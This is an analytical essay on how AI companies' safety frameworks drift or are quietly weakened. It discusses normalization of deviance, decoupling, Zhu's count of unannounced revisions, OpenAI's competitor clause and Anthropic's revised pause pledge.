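Leading companies and those that follow them both seem to see influencing coming rules as a good reason to act early, and the evidence for this motive is stronger. By June 2026 the American government was already holding back releases. Hashim reports that the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that Altman told staff the government would approve customers one by one. Altman said OpenAI did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. Companies are more comfortable with evaluators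 they choose themselves, and CNA reports that they were presenting such evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

This motive doesn't require companies to oppose all regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them. If such a law passed, Anthropic would have a head start. Amodei also presented his principles as a minimum and opposed a broad federal law that would override state laws, which would be odd if he only wanted lighter rules.

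The effect of scrutiny is clearest in the terms of the agreements. Reuters reported in the week of 12 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and openness about any cuts. The next day Anthropic announced that it would have no veto. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open in negotiations. That change may have come before the Reuters report, in which case METR's bargaining deserves more credit than the press coverage. Either way, Anthropic agreed to much of what outsiders had specifically requested.

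But more scrutiny doesn't reliably produce better terms. OpenAI had faced more scrutiny than Anthropic, over the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the dismissals, yet it gave its assessors worse terms. METR could bargain with Anthropic because Anthropic had made a public promise and needed a credible partner to keep it. OpenAI had made the same promise, but by the time it announced its agreements it was citing the accord, which sets a lower standard than that promise.

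## How norms weaken again

AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, so they can change them. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026, less than seven months before its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

Sociologists have described two ways an organisation can stop following a rule it still professes. In normalization of deviance, breaking a safety rule comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. In decoupling, an organisation keeps a formal policy for show but doesn't follow it in practice. But a company may also change a rule because it has learned that the rule was bad, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened.

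### Drift without bad faith

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would make the boosters' O-ring seals fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

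The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Engineers had seen and openly recorded seal erosion on earlier flights, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely.

Emilio Barkett and three colleagues apply her idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They describe four causes of drift and illustrate them with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the *Challenger* disaster, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

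Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. NASA's schedule had already slipped several times. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now they could stop one only by proving it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal at AI companies, where a worrying test result can delay a release. This seems to describe the OpenAI executives who answered a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to move fast.

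People also draw false assurance from past success. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster (an invented figure), there would still be a 38% chance that 24 launches in a row would go well (0.96²⁴), so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out a serious danger. AI companies can infer even less from their uneventful releases and good test scores than NASA could from its launch record, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

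Structural secrecy keeps information from people who need it, even when no one is hiding it. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. Staff had become used to handling small faults without reporting them, so the people who could have acted on the information never got it. In an AI company, safety researchers may likewise write up a finding that doesn't influence the people who decide on the release.

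Independent oversight can erode as regulators and companies learn to trust each other. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues think this may be the most advanced of the four problems in AI, because the companies define, run and enforce their own tests. METR's staff have since moved into Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR.

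Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them unusually well. They say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies from five industries, including aviation and healthcare, that found such drift in every one. That suggests drift is common, but many organisations may drift without a disaster.

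The analogy is also imperfect. Engineers can measure the erosion of a seal, but there is no agreed measure of how close an AI model is to failing. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help much if the pressures stay the same, though they admit that this is hard to verify. They also accept that companies learning under difficult conditions could explain everything they observe.

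### Rules kept for show

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which an organisation adopts the formal policies that outsiders expect but works however it chooses. The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care and cut their emissions more slowly than non-members may be an example.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several AI releases that fit this pattern. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that questioned the release of Grok 4.5. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having high cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own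 for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics found the text unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

xAI's policy barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Grok Code Fast 1, the xAI model mentioned earlier, scored 71.9%, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that xAI published no account of the change.

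Normalization of deviance could explain the same events. Staff at xAI may have sincerely thought that the test didn't matter for a coding model, and when nothing went wrong, the limit may have begun to seem pointless. Outsiders can see the rule and the release, but not what the staff believed. They can also look at when a company loosens its rules and which changes it leaves out of its own account.

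| Explanation | What staff believe | When rules loosen | Changes the company doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | The practice is safe | After competitive events, or breaches that did no visible harm | Whatever the writers overlooked, in either direction |
| Decoupling | The policy is mainly for outsiders | When following it becomes expensive | Mostly the unwelcome ones |
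| Learning | The old rule was mistaken | After new information about safety | Few important ones |

Barkett and colleagues propose using timing to help distinguish normalization from learning. Zhu uses the unmentioned changes to distinguish structural secrecy from decoupling. The other entries are inferences.

### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, 43 documents in all, along with what the companies published about their revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the company will or may do something.

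A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section didn't.

Zhu then asked what a person would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. A change was announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned only the kind of commitment, and silent if it didn't mention even that. Let M be the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent. The silent revision rate is

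strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

For example, Anthropic made five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. Both rates are zero because it published a marked-up copy that showed every edit. The version history and changelog describe three of the changes, mention one vaguely, and omit the other. Based on those two documents alone, the strict rate would be (1 + 1) / 5 = 40%, and the lenient rate 1 / 5 = 20%.

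| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes silent on the strict standard | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes silent on the lenient standard | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Traced changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Weakenings silent on the strict standard | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings silent on the strict standard | 28 of 54 | 52% |

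Only the 75% figure includes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

That figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from a single revision by Meta. If all 173 counted as strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of the changes. When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it, but they also added many new ones.

The gap between 70% and 52% is what decoupling predicts, but it nearly disappears on the lenient standard, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to leave out weakenings and strengthenings altogether, but they more often mentioned the subject of a weakened promise without saying that it had become weaker. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It changed "2020-2024 rates" to "historical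 rates" and dropped the "2x" figure, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu doesn't infer bad intentions from the gap, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new measures. Structural secrecy could explain why so many announcements are vague, because people describe a revision by its themes and lose track of individual promises. But it doesn't explain why announcements cover weakenings less well than new measures.

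A long explanation of a revision can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet by the strict standard it left 58 of the 86 material changes undisclosed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions, but not of version 3.0, the largest. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction, which goes further than the existing legal duties to explain revisions.

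The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models did the first pass, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models checked a sample and largely agreed on which changes were material and whether they weakened a promise, but agreed less on whether the company had announced them. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to that last judgement. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, it fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%.

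The comparison between weakenings and strengthenings also relies on few cases. The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but four of the eight contain at most four strengthenings each. It is also unclear whether 64% is high, because Zhu had no comparable figure for safety standards in other industries. The study gives stronger support to the claim that readers can't rely on companies' summaries than to any particular explanation of why.

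### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI announced one important weakening in April 2025, when it published version 2 of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A new clause, listed in the changelog, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

The argument for such a clause is that holding back a dangerous model protects people less once an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. Under the conditions OpenAI set, it would have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

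These conditions make the clause more defensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lowers OpenAI's threshold for abandoning a norm, since one other company's conduct is enough. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could let a second company relax, and that company's release could let a third relax, while each truthfully claimed to be more careful than someone else. The title of a 2025 paper by Sam Coggins and colleagues, cited by Barkett and colleagues, makes the broader criticism that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

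Other companies made similar provisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the appendix remains in *Version 3.4* (2026). Barkett and colleagues expected such provisions to become more entrenched if norms were drifting.

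But escape clauses are older than these revisions. When METR introduced such policies in 2023, it suggested one for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. A company using METR's clause would have had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its development was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge only that it has made an adjustment. That weaker requirement is better evidence that norms have weakened than the fact that OpenAI has an escape clause.

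Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was again rewriting its framework after Astra neared a critical level of cyber capability. The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. This revision seems closer to learning because it followed new evidence of danger, though a company can also respond to an incident by weakening its rules.

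### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels of danger and set out protections for each. Its central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

The promise began to soften before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its general statement about pausing with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when it couldn't meet a standard immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, and promised to pause training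 in one specified case.

The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed another change in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections. His article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level before it reached the third. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, but the detailed tests for warning signs that it had also promised were missing. Anthropic's main version history didn't mention the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

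Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Anthropic now promised to delay development only while it had a significant lead over its competitors and needed time to make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but even an extensive laboratory trial hadn't shown whether they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the protections for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have gone against the policy's intent.

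Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more warmly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But he thought it had also encouraged the company to concentrate on a few security measures and neglect ordinary ones. He saw no plausible way to build the fourth level of protections in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, and he doubted that pausing alone would make the world safer. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself, although the policy had always allowed revisions if competitors made no similar commitments.

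In 2024 the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome, writing that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes them, along with Karnofsky, who described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and Anthropic's own explanation is similar. But she concludes that someone other than the companies should write the rules, while Karnofsky wants companies to be free to improve theirs.

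Gallagher also criticizes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. She says it defines levels of risk without binding the company to any particular protection. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic wrote one document for the law and another "for real". This reverses the usual form of decoupling, in which the official policy is stricter than the practice. Anthropic's voluntary policy was stricter than the document it wrote for the law, so the company could weaken the voluntary policy without weakening its commitments under the law.

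### When a revision is learning

Karnofsky thinks people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. Lovely agrees that companies should update their policies, but wants them to distinguish clarifying a detail from going back on a promise. Neither position settles the case of the pause pledge, because Anthropic cited both the ambiguity of its tests, which is new information about safety, and the behaviour of its competitors, which isn't. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

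Even without competitors, ambiguous tests would be a good reason to stop relying on sharp thresholds, but they could equally support a stricter rule, such as pausing whenever a company can't show that the risk is low. Anthropic itself responded to ambiguity in May 2025 by adding protections as a precaution. Most of the case for removing the pause therefore depends on competition and on how hard the higher protections would be to build.

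The pledge was meant to hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher levels within two years. Removing the pledge at that point was a retreat from a promise, even if the promise was unwise. Karnofsky may still be right that a lone pause would achieve little. Anthropic was open about this main change, so decoupling is a less likely explanation for it. It was less open about smaller changes, such as dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger protections.

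A revision is also more likely to reflect learning if the company replaces the old rule with something outsiders can check. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of former goals beside an account of what happened to them. One goal was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported meeting it in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can compare the reported result with the original goal, but Anthropic itself judges whether it met the goal.

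The October roadmap also included a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced a different kind of pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

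Amodei said the six-week delay was proactive, not a response to a particular risk. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The delays were expensive and came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, so they are fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety even when no pledge requires it to. But the new promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes, whereas under the 2023 policy outsiders could at least ask whether the company had met its own stated condition for pausing.
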